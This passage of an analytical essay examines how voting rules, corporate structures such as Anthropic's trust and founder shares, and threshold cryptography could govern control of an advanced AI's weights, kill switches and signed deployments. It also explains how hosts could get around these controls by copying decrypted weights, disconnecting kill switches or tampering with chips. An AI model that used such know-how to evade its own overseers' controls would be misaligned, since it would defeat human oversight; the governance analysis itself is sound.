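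The original Intelsat had a similar structure but different voting requirements for important decisions. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the 1964 interim agreements weighted votes by use of the system, estimated at first from international telephone traffic. The United States began with 60.1 percent of the votes, and its share stayed above half because new members could never hold more than 17 percent in total.

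Fourteen kinds of important decision needed the US votes plus another 12.5 percent. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5 percent between them, so the European members could also veto these decisions if they voted as a bloc. For some decisions, such as those on the budget, contracts and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 percent after 60 days without agreement. The United States could then proceed with the votes of Canada, Australia and Japan, so the Europeans lost their veto.

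For 60 days, any split between the United States and Europe on those matters was in the core, meaning it was stable. After that, the only stable division gave everything to the United States. Like any holder of an expiring veto, Europe could demand no more than the others would lose by waiting.

New members could also have weakened Europe's position. If countries outside Europe had joined with about 4.4 percent of the votes and sided with the United States, it could have reached the extra 12.5 percent without any European support. (This calculation assumes that the founders' shares shrank in proportion, as the agreements provided.)

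Definitive agreements replaced the interim ones in 1973 and capped the US share at 40 percent. Such a cap takes away a member's majority, but under a plain two-thirds rule a member with 40 percent can still block everything, because the others have only 60. If a future AI project began with a dominant member and promised to reduce its power later, the cap would have to be a third or less to end that member's veto over two-thirds decisions.

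The United States had expected to lose influence. Forethought explains that the country cared most about the early choices, especially the type of satellite, and was willing to give up later control to make them quickly. An AI project might offer its dominant member a much better version of this bargain. If the first coalition can make its control permanent, or if a high quota protects the first objective, a state may need influence only in the early years.

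A member of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) can hold a veto without a majority of the votes. According to Forethought's survey of international organizations, the IMF requires 70 percent of the votes for investment decisions and 85 percent for amendments and for changes to members' quotas, the financial shares on which votes depend. Only the United States has more than 15 percent of the votes and can therefore block an 85 percent decision alone. It can't block a 70 percent decision alone, because that takes more than 30 percent.

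Under an 85 percent quota, the United States would keep its veto in Forethought's AI project, and any country that bought more than 15 of the 23 points on sale would gain one too. China, which Forethought wants to invite, could therefore buy a veto over the AI's objective. The eight smaller founders would not gain a veto even if they voted together, because their combined 15 percent would fall just short of the share needed.

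The five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council are its veto players, but any seven elected members can also block a resolution, because that would leave only eight of the nine votes it needs. Forethought reports that the permanent members insisted on the veto and everyone else insisted on the supermajority. If the Council controlled an AI, the five vetoes would probably make the AI's first objective hard to change. Forethought cites the risk of a Security Council stalemate as a drawback of any UN-led project.

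| Rule | What a decision needs | Veto players | Stable divisions, if the rule governed an AI's benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat for AGI, ordinary decisions | More than half the votes | United States, which also wins alone | Everything to the United States |
| Intelsat for AGI, major decisions | Two thirds of votes and six of nine founders | United States | Everything to the United States |
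| Intelsat in 1964, important decisions | US votes plus 12.5% | United States, and Europe if it votes as a bloc | Any split between the two |
| The same, on some matters after 60 days | US votes plus 8.5% | United States | Everything to the United States |
| IMF, amendments and quotas | 85% of votes | United States | Everything to the United States |
| Security Council | Nine of 15, with no permanent member opposed | Five permanent members | Any split among the five |

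None of these organizations works the way the last column suggests. Intelsat made most of its decisions unanimously, and the IMF's executive board seldom holds a formal vote. Members may have preferred to keep partners content, or they may have made concessions in advance because everyone knew how a vote would go, and the record fits both explanations. Much of these bodies' work also creates benefits for all their members, whereas the division game assumes a fixed sum.

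A dominant state may refuse to join without a veto. The International Seabed Authority did not adopt weighted voting, and the United States never became a member. Forethought gives the same reason for proposing that the United States hold 52 percent of the votes, which it calls a concession to feasibility. Otherwise, the United States could develop AI alone, and the smaller founders would have no votes.

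### Anthropic's founders and its trust

Founders, investors, employees and, in some cases, a body with a public mission share control of AI companies. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has one of the more elaborate structures. In October 2026 it filed to sell shares to the public, and Libnanews' *Anthropic* reports that the shares began trading on 19 November.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of stock, two of which matter most for control. The Founder LLC, a company owned by seven of the co-founders, holds a single Class F share with 50.1 percent of the votes on general stockholder matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial interest in the company, holds Class T stock and can elect and remove a majority of the board. Neither class has any claim on profits.

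The Founder LLC can win votes on general stockholder matters alone, even if all the ordinary shareholders oppose it. The United States has the same power over ordinary decisions in Forethought's project. Issuing new Anthropic stock doesn't dilute the Founder LLC's power, because the weight of the Class F share adjusts.

The majority game now takes place among the founders. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out that any four of the seven normally control the 50.1 percent, because each has one vote inside the Founder LLC. No founder, including the chief executive, has a veto. By the formula from an earlier section, a quota of four out of seven guarantees a stable choice only if the founders disagree along a single dimension. But some decisions within the LLC need more than a majority, and if the founders can't reach a decision, their share generally follows the votes of the ordinary shareholders.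 A deadlock therefore shifts control to investors, which gives the founders a reason to compromise.

*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes a plan for the trust to elect one of five directors at first, then two, then three. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that by October 2026 the board had seven seats, with four filled by the trust, two by common stockholders, and one by preferred stockholders.

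However, one of the trust's four seats was vacant, which left three directors on each side, and the chief executive could break a tie. If the directors had split according to who elected them, the three chosen by stockholders would have won. The trust could regain its majority by filling the seat. Directors don't have to vote with whoever chose them, so this is the most extreme case, but it shows that one vacancy and a tie-breaking vote can reverse a majority of one.

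The trust's position also depends on who can change the trust itself. According to public statements collected in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a sufficiently large supermajority of stockholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The trust's legal designers described this as "a kind of failsafe against the actions of the Voting Trustees". In October 2026, loops found no such power in Anthropic's certificate of incorporation, which required the trust's own consent to convert its share into common stock. The override would therefore have to be in the trust agreement, which was not public at the time.

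The stock offering changed the balance of power between the founders and the trust. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the filing that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. Employees vote through their own class of stock, which carries votes only on certain matters.

This makes the trust's control of the board conditional. If overruling the trust requires both the founders and the employees, each of those groups can veto the trust's removal, but the trust cannot. The two groups may not be independent, though, because the founders run the company and so have a good deal of influence over who works there and on what terms.

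The founders can also lose their power. If fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 consecutive days, Anthropic takes back the Class F share without payment 450 days later. Ordinary shareholders would then elect the minority of directors, and the trust, if it still existed, would keep the majority. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic at that point, though he thinks it looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety.

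Directors and managers decide what the AI should do. The founders and the trust choose directors, but their shares give them no direct vote on those decisions. So an outvoted party would have to change the board first, which takes longer than voting down a proposal.

### OpenAI and open investment

When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation received about a quarter of the equity and the right to appoint and remove all the directors of the for-profit company. The Foundation can therefore choose the company's board alone. Microsoft held a slightly larger stake but had no comparable right. Any contest over control would take place within the Foundation's own board, where a majority could shift, as it could among Anthropic's founders.

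Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who has written about advanced AI since the 1990s, proposes a much wider set of owners in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025). Under his model, people and governments around the world could buy shares in a publicly traded AI company. One version caps any single country's stake at a high level, such as 20 percent.

If that limit applied to votes, three countries at the limit could outvote everyone else, and two could block a two-thirds decision. No country would have a veto unless decisions required more than 80 percent of the votes. Under simple majority rule, the company would therefore have no veto player, much like the examples with an empty core.

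But Bostrom also allows for different classes of shares, with, for illustration, 1, 10 or 1,000 votes each. If one share in every 500 carried 1,000 votes and the rest carried one, the holders of the 1,000-vote shares would have slightly more than two thirds of the votes. A limit on how many shares a country may own would then do little to limit its power. Bostrom would prefer both profits and votes to be widely distributed.

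The host government has a veto in this model even if it owns no shares. It can forbid the company to develop or deploy a product, and it can halt work on more advanced models until they meet safety standards. Bostrom wants it to give up some other powers, for example by promising not to nationalize the company, tax it punitively or force foreigners to sell their shares. Other governments could veto the AI's use only in their own territory.

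Investors would have one protection that members of a consortium dividing its benefits by vote would lack. A company normally pays the same dividend on every share of a class, so a majority of shareholders can't simply vote to take the minority's dividends. Bostrom's case for the model rests largely on such property rights, which he thinks may be more reliable than a new scheme written for AI. These rights protect dividends but not every benefit, since a controlling group could still decide who may use the AI and for what, or sell its services cheaply to a company it owns.

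### Votes on paper and control of the machines

All these rules determine who may decide, but physical control of the AI depends on where its data centres are. Forethought proposes putting half of the project's computing power in the United States and the rest in other founding countries. It fears that the United States might seize the data centres on its territory once AGI exists, and proposes kill switches and divided model weights as a defense. The next section examines these measures.

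Suppose those defenses failed and the United States kept the weights and half of the chips. Whether a seizure would pay depends on how much of the AI's value half the computing power preserves:

| How value depends on computing power | What half the chips preserve | Compared with 52% of the joint value |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion | 50% | Slightly less, so a seizure doesn't pay |
| With its square root | 71% | Much more, so a seizure pays |

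If the other founders also had the weights, their half of the chips would give them 71 percent of the joint value in the second case. The two sides could then claim 142 percent between them by separating, so no division of the joint value could give both enough to stay, whatever the treaty's voting rules.

Members can also use the supply chain as a veto. The Netherlands makes the most advanced machines for printing chips, and Forethought lists the threat to withhold such equipment among the ways to get the United States to negotiate. But withholding it would mainly delay the next generation of chips, while the chips already in American data centres would keep running, so this kind of veto is strongest before the AI exists.

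AI companies often depend on other companies for the machines they run on. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that Anthropic's filing reveals $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure. Mowshowitz puts its total computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. According to the filing, the company's non-voting Class N shares belong mainly to strategic business partners. A partner that owned such shares and also leased data centres to Anthropic would have no vote but could cause great disruption by refusing service. Contracts and courts make refusing difficult, and the partner would lose a large customer, but this power does not come from Class F or Class T stock.

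Bostrom also suggests placing a significant portion of the company's data centres in other countries, partly to make it harder for any government to expropriate the company. If the United States broke its promises, those countries could seize the machines on their territory as a last resort, even if they had sold all their shares.

Staff can hold a similar power even without a vote. In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board used its undisputed authority to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. The board could not run the company without its employees, and most of them threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Within days Altman was back and most of the board had left.

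## Can cryptography enforce a supermajority rule over an AI?

An AI's weights are a file, so principals who distrust one another can encrypt the file and divide the key among themselves. If their charter requires seven votes out of nine, they can divide the key so that any seven of them can decrypt the file but no six can. Nobody has to police a group of six, because their shares don't contain enough information to decrypt it. Cryptographers have known how to do this since 1979, and the method extends to every kind of voting rule, including rules with vetoes. The method gives much less control over what happens after the file is decrypted.

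### A key that any two of three can use

The standard method, from the cryptographer Adi Shamir, relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line, while one point leaves the slope open. Suppose A, B and C want any two of them to be able to use a secret key, the number 5. Somebody picks a random slope, say 3, and draws the line 5 + 3x, whose height at x = 0 is the key. A, B and C receive the heights at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 8, 11 and 14. These heights are their *shares*.

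If A and C cooperate, they can see that the line rises from 8 to 14 in two steps, so its slope is 3. Going back one step from A's point gives 8 − 3 = 5. A and B can find this value the same way, and so can B and C.

A alone can't even narrow down the possible keys, provided that the arithmetic is *modulo 17*. Numbers then wrap around after 16, as hours do on a clock, so 17 counts as 0 and 25 as 8. For each of the 17 possible keys, exactly one slope fits A's share. If the key were 12, the slope would be 13, because 12 + 13 = 25, which counts as 8. All the slopes were equally likely, so A's share fits every key equally well. Real systems replace 17 with a prime number of 70 digits or more, so guessing the key is hopeless.

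Higher quotas need curves instead of lines. Three points determine a parabola, and seven determine a curve of degree six, which a quota of seven out of nine requires.

Shamir (1979), in *How to Share a Secret*, compares this with a puzzle about padlocks. Eleven scientists want to lock up their documents so that any six of them, but no fewer, can open the cabinet. They would need 462 padlocks, and each scientist would have to carry 252 keys. With Shamir's method, each carries one number no longer than the secret.

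Shamir also saw the connection with voting. If a group's key required every member's share, each member would have a veto that could "paralyze the activities of the group". A lower quota lets a large enough majority act, while a large enough minority can still block it. Members with more votes can hold more shares. In Shamir's example, signing a company check takes three shares, and the president holds three, each vice-president two and each other executive one.

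### Any voting rule can become a key

A key's *access structure* is the list of groups that can jointly use it. The only condition on the list is that a group able to use the key can still use it after adding members. Simple games meet the same condition, since a winning coalition still wins if somebody joins it. *A Characterization of Ideal Weighted Secret Sharing Schemes* (Hameed and Slinko, 2013) therefore treats an access structure as a simple game and uses the terms winning coalition, quota and veto for both.

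Ito, Saito and Nishizeki (1993), in *Multiple assignment scheme for sharing secret*, proved that every such list is achievable. The padlock puzzle shows why:

1. List the largest losing coalitions, those that would win if anyone else joined.
2. For each of them, create a random number and give it to everybody outside that coalition. Choose the numbers so that they all add up to the key.
3. Any losing coalition is part of one of the coalitions on the list, so it lacks the number that all of that coalition's members lack.
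4. A winning coalition is never part of a losing one. For every number, at least one of its members therefore holds a copy, and together they can add up the key.

For nine principals and a quota of five, this method takes 126 numbers, and each principal holds 70 of them. It works for any rule but is clumsy. *Generalized Secret Sharing and Monotone Functions* (Benaloh and Leichter, 1990) describes a simpler method, which writes the rule using "and", "or" and "at least k of" and splits the key one operator at a time.

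Suppose a charter requires consent from A and at least five of the eight other principals. The key is again 5, modulo 17.

1. The word "and" calls for two numbers that add up to the key. Pick one at random, say 9. The other must be 13, because 9 + 13 = 22, which counts as 5.
2. Give 9 to A.
3. Share 13 among the eight others by Shamir's method, on a curve that any five points determine.

A alone knows only 9, and the other eight together know only 13. Each number fits every possible key equally well, so neither side can work out the key without the other. A is therefore a veto player, and the veto needs no legal or physical enforcement.

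Weighted shares give the same result. If A holds four shares, eight others hold one each, and the key needs nine, then A and any five others have exactly enough, while the eight others without A are one share short.

Rules with several veto players are no harder. According to Hameed and Slinko, any game with veto players breaks down into a unanimity rule among the veto players and the rest of the group, which acts as one more player. For the UN Security Council, each of the five permanent members would get one number, and the ten elected members would share a sixth number that any four of them could recover. Here, though, a permanent member who abstained would block the resolution, because the key needs a contribution from each of them, whereas in the real Council an abstention is not a veto.

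Weighted shares can't enforce every rule. Suppose a key should open for A and B together, or for C and D together, but for no other pair. Benaloh and Leichter show that no assignment of weights does this. The larger shareholder in each pair must hold at least half of the quota, so those two could open the key together. A scheme that combines shares with "and" and "or" can enforce the rule with only four numbers. Benaloh and Leichter also show that most conceivable rules for large groups would need impossibly large shares, but a consortium of nine with a readable charter would not run into this limit.

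### Signing without assembling the key

With Shamir's method alone, the principals have to combine their shares to use the key, and whoever owns the computer that combines them could keep a copy of it. *Threshold cryptography* avoids this by having the principals perform a calculation together, so that the key never exists in one place.

The most mature use of cryptography here is the *digital signature*, a number that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given message and that anyone can check with the matching public key. If the machines that run an AI accept only versions with a valid signature, whoever controls the signing key decides which version runs.

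In a simplified example with the same numbers, the holder of the key 5 signs a message by picking a one-time random number r and calculating r + 5c, where c is a number derived from the message, here 4. A and B hold 8 and 11, and the line through their points meets x = 0 at 2 × 8 − 11 = 5.

1. A picks the random number 6 and sends 6 + 4 × 2 × 8 = 70, which counts as 2.
2. B picks the random number 14 and sends 14 − 4 × 11 = −30, which counts as 4.
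3. Anyone can add these up to get the signature, 6.

A single signer with the key 5 and the random number 20 (6 + 14) would also have got 6, because 20 + 4 × 5 = 40, which counts as 6. A and B got this result without revealing their shares to each other, because each one's random number hides their share.

The best-known protocol of this kind is FROST, which Connolly, Komlo and colleagues (2024) specify in *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures*. Its signers exchange two rounds of messages and use extra random numbers to prevent forgery. Three of its features matter for a consortium:

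- The result looks like one person's signature. An excluded principal could see that a winning coalition had acted, but not who was in it. That would make retaliation harder, so a consortium might prefer to collect separate signatures.
- Every signer chosen for an attempt must finish it. One who drops out halfway stalls that attempt, and the others have to start again without it.
- The specification leaves open how the shares come into being. If a trusted dealer creates the key and hands out the shares, the dealer knows the key. A company that trained the AI would be a poor choice of dealer for a scheme meant to limit that company's power. The members can avoid this by generating the key jointly.

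Standards for such methods are still in preparation. In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked cryptographers to submit threshold schemes for public review. In the *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes*, Brandão and Peralta (2026) describe the aim as computing with a key "without combining the private/secret key in any single place". By November, NIST had held three rounds of preview talks and listed 60 entries, but had set no deadline for full submissions. Forty of the 60 involve signatures, and only six involve *fully homomorphic encryption*, which computes on data without decrypting it. Signing a new version of an AI is therefore much closer to routine practice than running the AI on encrypted weights.

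### Approvals inside one company

AI companies already require more than one person's consent for some actions, usually through *multi-party authorization*, which is ordinary software that checks whether enough people have approved a request before allowing it. In May 2025, when it introduced stricter protections for its most capable models, Anthropic reported more than 100 security controls, including two-person approval for access to model weights. Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave its systems, which slows theft of the weights because they are a very large file. If a model took up a terabyte and only ten gigabytes a day could leave, a thief would need 100 days to steal it.

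OpenAI's *Securing research infrastructure for advanced AI*, from the time of GPT-4, describes a tool for granting employees access to the company's systems. Some roles require approval from several people. Access to the weights of unreleased models is one such case, according to Maginative's trade-press summary, *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure*.

These controls protect a company against a dishonest or hacked employee. They would do less for a consortium, because the approvers all answer to the same managers and an administrator at the company can get around the rule by changing "two approvals" to "one" in the software. Nobody can change the number of points needed to determine a curve. The quota also has a different purpose. Requiring approval from any two of 50 engineers makes it harder for one person to steal, but it doesn't measure what a majority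 wants.

A better precedent is the key that protects the internet's domain names. ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates them, uses the key to sign data at the top of the naming system so that computers can check that the data are genuine. The key stays inside tamper-resistant devices at two sites, in California and Virginia. About four times a year, staff and volunteers from several countries gather at one of the sites for a scripted and filmed ceremony. Seven volunteers at each site control access to smart cards, and the device needs three of the seven cards to work. Seven more volunteers hold parts of the code that would restore a backup, and any five parts are enough.

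The arrangement has lasted since 2010, but cryptography alone doesn't enforce it. When the pandemic stopped travel in 2020, several volunteers sent the keys to their safe-deposit boxes to ICANN's staff, who held the ceremony without them. Everyone agreed to this and people could watch online, but that day the three-out-of-seven rule depended on trusting the staff.

ICANN also has an advantage that a shared AI lacks. Millions of computers with different owners check its signatures, so nobody can switch off the check for everyone. The machines that check an AI's signature might all be in a few data centres, where the operator could remove the check.

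### What a key can control

A consortium could require a joint key for several kinds of decision, and refusing to cooperate has a different effect in each:

| Decision | What needs the joint key | What happens if too few members cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| Decrypting the weights | Opening the encrypted file | Nobody can start the AI from that file |
| Changing the objective | A signature on the new version | The old version keeps running |
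| Deploying a model | A signature on the release | The model stays in testing |
| Halting by order | A signature on a command to stop | The AI keeps running |
| Halting by default | A new permit every month | The AI stops when the old permit expires |

The last two rows describe the same power with opposite defaults. With a quota of six out of nine, four principals can keep the AI running if halting it requires an order, or stop it if running it requires a permit. Choosing between these designs may matter more than choosing between a quota of six and a quota of seven.

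*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) suggests more decisions that could require a key, though its proposals are for a project run by the US government alone. An expert board would have to approve the training of new models and any expansion of what existing systems may do. Technical staff and project leaders could each trigger an emergency pause. The paper also recommends research into building controls into AI chips. If chips could not start a large training run without a signed permit, the board's approval would be a technical requirement as well as a legal one.

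### Blocking by refusing, halting or losing a share

A quota for acting also sets how many principals can block action. With a 6-of-9 key, any four can prevent its use by not taking part, because only five would be left. They don't need a reason or a vote to do this.

A lost share has the same effect as a permanent refusal. If a state collapses, or a fire destroys the device that holds its share, nobody can use that share to help unlock the weights. With a quota of eight out of nine, two such losses would lock everyone out for good, and under unanimity one would be enough. A charter with a quota of eight therefore needs a backup, and whoever controls the backup becomes another party to the agreement.

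Shamir recommends a quota just above half when both theft and loss are a concern. A 5-of-9 key survives the loss of any four shares and the theft of any four. But if the key controls an AI, a quota of five also lets a bare majority take over, so a consortium has to weigh the safety of its file against protection from its own majority.

An off switch changes the rule even more. Suppose any six of nine founders can unlock an AI, and each founder also has a switch that stops it. The AI then runs only as long as none of the nine objects, so running it requires unanimity. In general, a coalition can keep the AI running against everyone else's wishes only if it includes enough founders to unlock it and leaves too few outside to halt it.

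| Founders needed to halt the AI | Founders needed to keep it running against the rest |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 7 |
| 4 or more | 6 |

A halt quota of two or three, which an earlier section found to be a good compromise between safety and needless interruptions, therefore raises the effective quota for controlling the AI to eight or seven, respectively. This protects small founders from a bare majority, but it also lets any two or three of them hold out.

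### Forethought's split weights

Forethought's proposal for an "Intelsat for AGI" combines several of these devices. "If technically feasible", it would encrypt the model weights and give each of the nine founding members a part, so that decryption would require the agreement of two thirds of them. It would also install kill switches in the data centres that the leaders of all the founding members could access. Both measures are meant to defend the project against an American seizure of the data centres.

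The project's voting rule gives the United States a veto over major decisions, but the key doesn't enforce it. Any six of the nine founders can decrypt the weights, however many votes they hold. Of the 84 possible groups of six, 28 exclude the United States, and any of these could do so without American consent or a valid vote.

This would change how the project's benefits could be divided. Under the voting rule, the only stable division gives the United States everything. But no principal can receive more in the core than the others would lose if it left. If the other eight founders unlocked the weights and ran the AI on the half of the chips outside the United States, they would keep 50 or 71 percent of its value, by the two estimates in the last section. No stable division could then give the United States more than 50 percent in the first case or 29 percent in the second. This assumes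 that the United States couldn't stop the others or punish them for breaking the treaty, which is a strong assumption.

The mismatch could also let a minority block routine business. The United States can make ordinary decisions alone under the treaty, but it needs five other founders to unlock the weights. If restarting the AI after maintenance meant decrypting the weights again, four small founders could prevent the restart.

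The founders could use Benaloh and Leichter's "and" construction to make the key follow the voting rule. They would split the key into two numbers, share one in proportion to votes with a quota of two thirds, and share the other equally among the founders with a quota of six. No group could then open the weights unless it could also pass a major decision. The United States still couldn't open them alone, so the protection against a seizure before decryption would remain.

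But this version has a drawback if the United States keeps a decrypted copy from an earlier run and then leaves the project. With a matching key, the United States could withhold its part and keep the other founders from opening the file, whereas Forethought's key would let them go on without it. So the founders have to choose between a key that respects the American veto and one that still works if the United States defects.

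Votes also shift because the project sells 23 percent of its equity in stages. If key shares were allocated by votes, the consortium would have to issue new ones after every sale. Shamir's method makes it easy to issue new shares for the same key, but the old shares can still be combined to recover it. If the consortium raised its quota from five to seven, any five members who had kept their old shares could still open the file. To prevent this, the consortium would have to create a new key and destroy every copy of the file encrypted with the old one.

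Forethought doesn't specify how many founders must use the kill switch together. If each can use it alone, New Zealand can stop the AI even when the United States has the majority needed to run it. If all nine must act together, the United States can block a halt meant to restrain it. The number should therefore be at most eight, so that a halt never depends on the United States, and at least two, so that no single founder can use the switch for blackmail.

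The draft treaty leaves out the split weights and the kill switches. Its list of major decisions includes "enforcement" of the project's agreements, which might cover them. If it doesn't, the United States could decide by its own majority whether and how to build them.

### Once the weights are open

Encryption protects model weights in storage, but an ordinary computer needs them in readable form to answer a question, and a computer that can read them can copy them. OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* says companies face the same problem. Nearly all the benefit of model weights comes from using them online, so they have to be on machines that users and researchers can reach, which exposes them to attack.

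In a consortium, the attacker may be the owner of the machine that runs the AI. Six founders might vote in good faith to run it in an American data centre, and the operator could then keep a copy of the weights. A later vote could change who may open the original file, but it wouldn't affect the copy. A 6-of-9 key therefore controls the first use of the weights much better than later uses.

Splitting the AI's work among several computers, so that none of them ever holds the whole model, would close this gap, but it is still very slow. PUMA, a 2023 research system, divided a model with seven billion parameters among three computers and took about five minutes to produce one *token*, a word or part of a word. A single graphics processor normally produces tens of tokens per second with such a model, so PUMA was roughly ten thousand times slower. Later systems have cut the time to tens of seconds,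 still about a thousand times slower than normal, and leading models are far larger. Fully homomorphic encryption, which would let one computer do the work without being able to read the weights, also requires far more computation than running the model normally.

If encryption makes the AI a thousand times slower, any coalition with enough shares to decrypt the weights can get the same work from a thousandth of the chips by decrypting them. The founders would all benefit from the speedup, so they might agree to decrypt even though each would be safer if nobody did.

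*Confidential computing* requires much less computation. Some processors can decrypt data only inside the chip and issue a certificate identifying the program running there. The founders could set their key to decrypt the weights only for a chip with the right certificate. On recent AI chips, this slows a large model by only a few percent. But the founders would have to trust the chip's manufacturer, which vouches for the certificates, and whoever has physical access to the chip. In 2025, researchers with physical access to servers used inexpensive equipment to extract secret keys from processors with such protections. A state that hosts a data centre has the same access and far more money. In Forethought's project, American companies would also have designed most of the chips, so a safeguard meant to restrain the United States would depend partly on them.

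Kill switches have the same weakness. They control particular machines, so a host that has copied the weights can run them elsewhere. The host can also try to disconnect a switch on its own territory. A permit that chips must renew every month is harder to evade, because disconnected chips can't renew it and stop working, but a host with enough time could try to alter the chips.

### A perfect key for an unstable game

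Suppose all these problems were solved, so that the weights never leave the chips, nobody can tamper with the hardware, and every machine carries out exactly the instructions that enough principals have signed. Would the principals then be safe from a majority?

Cryptographers and game theorists mean different things by a threat. Brandão and Peralta explain that a threshold scheme stays secure as long as the number of corrupted parties doesn't exceed a set limit. The scheme protects the group from coalitions too small to meet the threshold, but the core is empty because of coalitions large enough to meet it. A majority can use its own valid shares to take over an AI without breaking the scheme.

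Suppose A, B and C go through the cycle of deals from the first section, and each new pair signs an instruction that divides the AI's computing time in its favor. The machines would carry out each instruction because it has two valid signatures, so the key would enforce every step of the cycle.

A and B could also use their signatures to replace the key with one that only they hold, which would make their control permanent. The principals can guard against this by using separate keys, with two signatures needed to allocate computing time and three to change the keys. This would stop A and B from permanently shutting C out, but any two principals could still reallocate computing time, so its division would be no more stable than before.

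If the principals want a stable division, they can also require all three signatures to set or change it. Before anyone knows who will win a contest for control, they could sign a schedule that gives each of them a third of the computing time. C would no longer have to rely on a promise from A and B, because they couldn't change the schedule without C's signature. The division would be stable because everyone has a veto, but C could use that veto to hold out for more than a third when the schedule needed changing. Cryptography can make either a two-signature or a three-signature rule very hard to evade, but only the three-signature rule gives this game a core.
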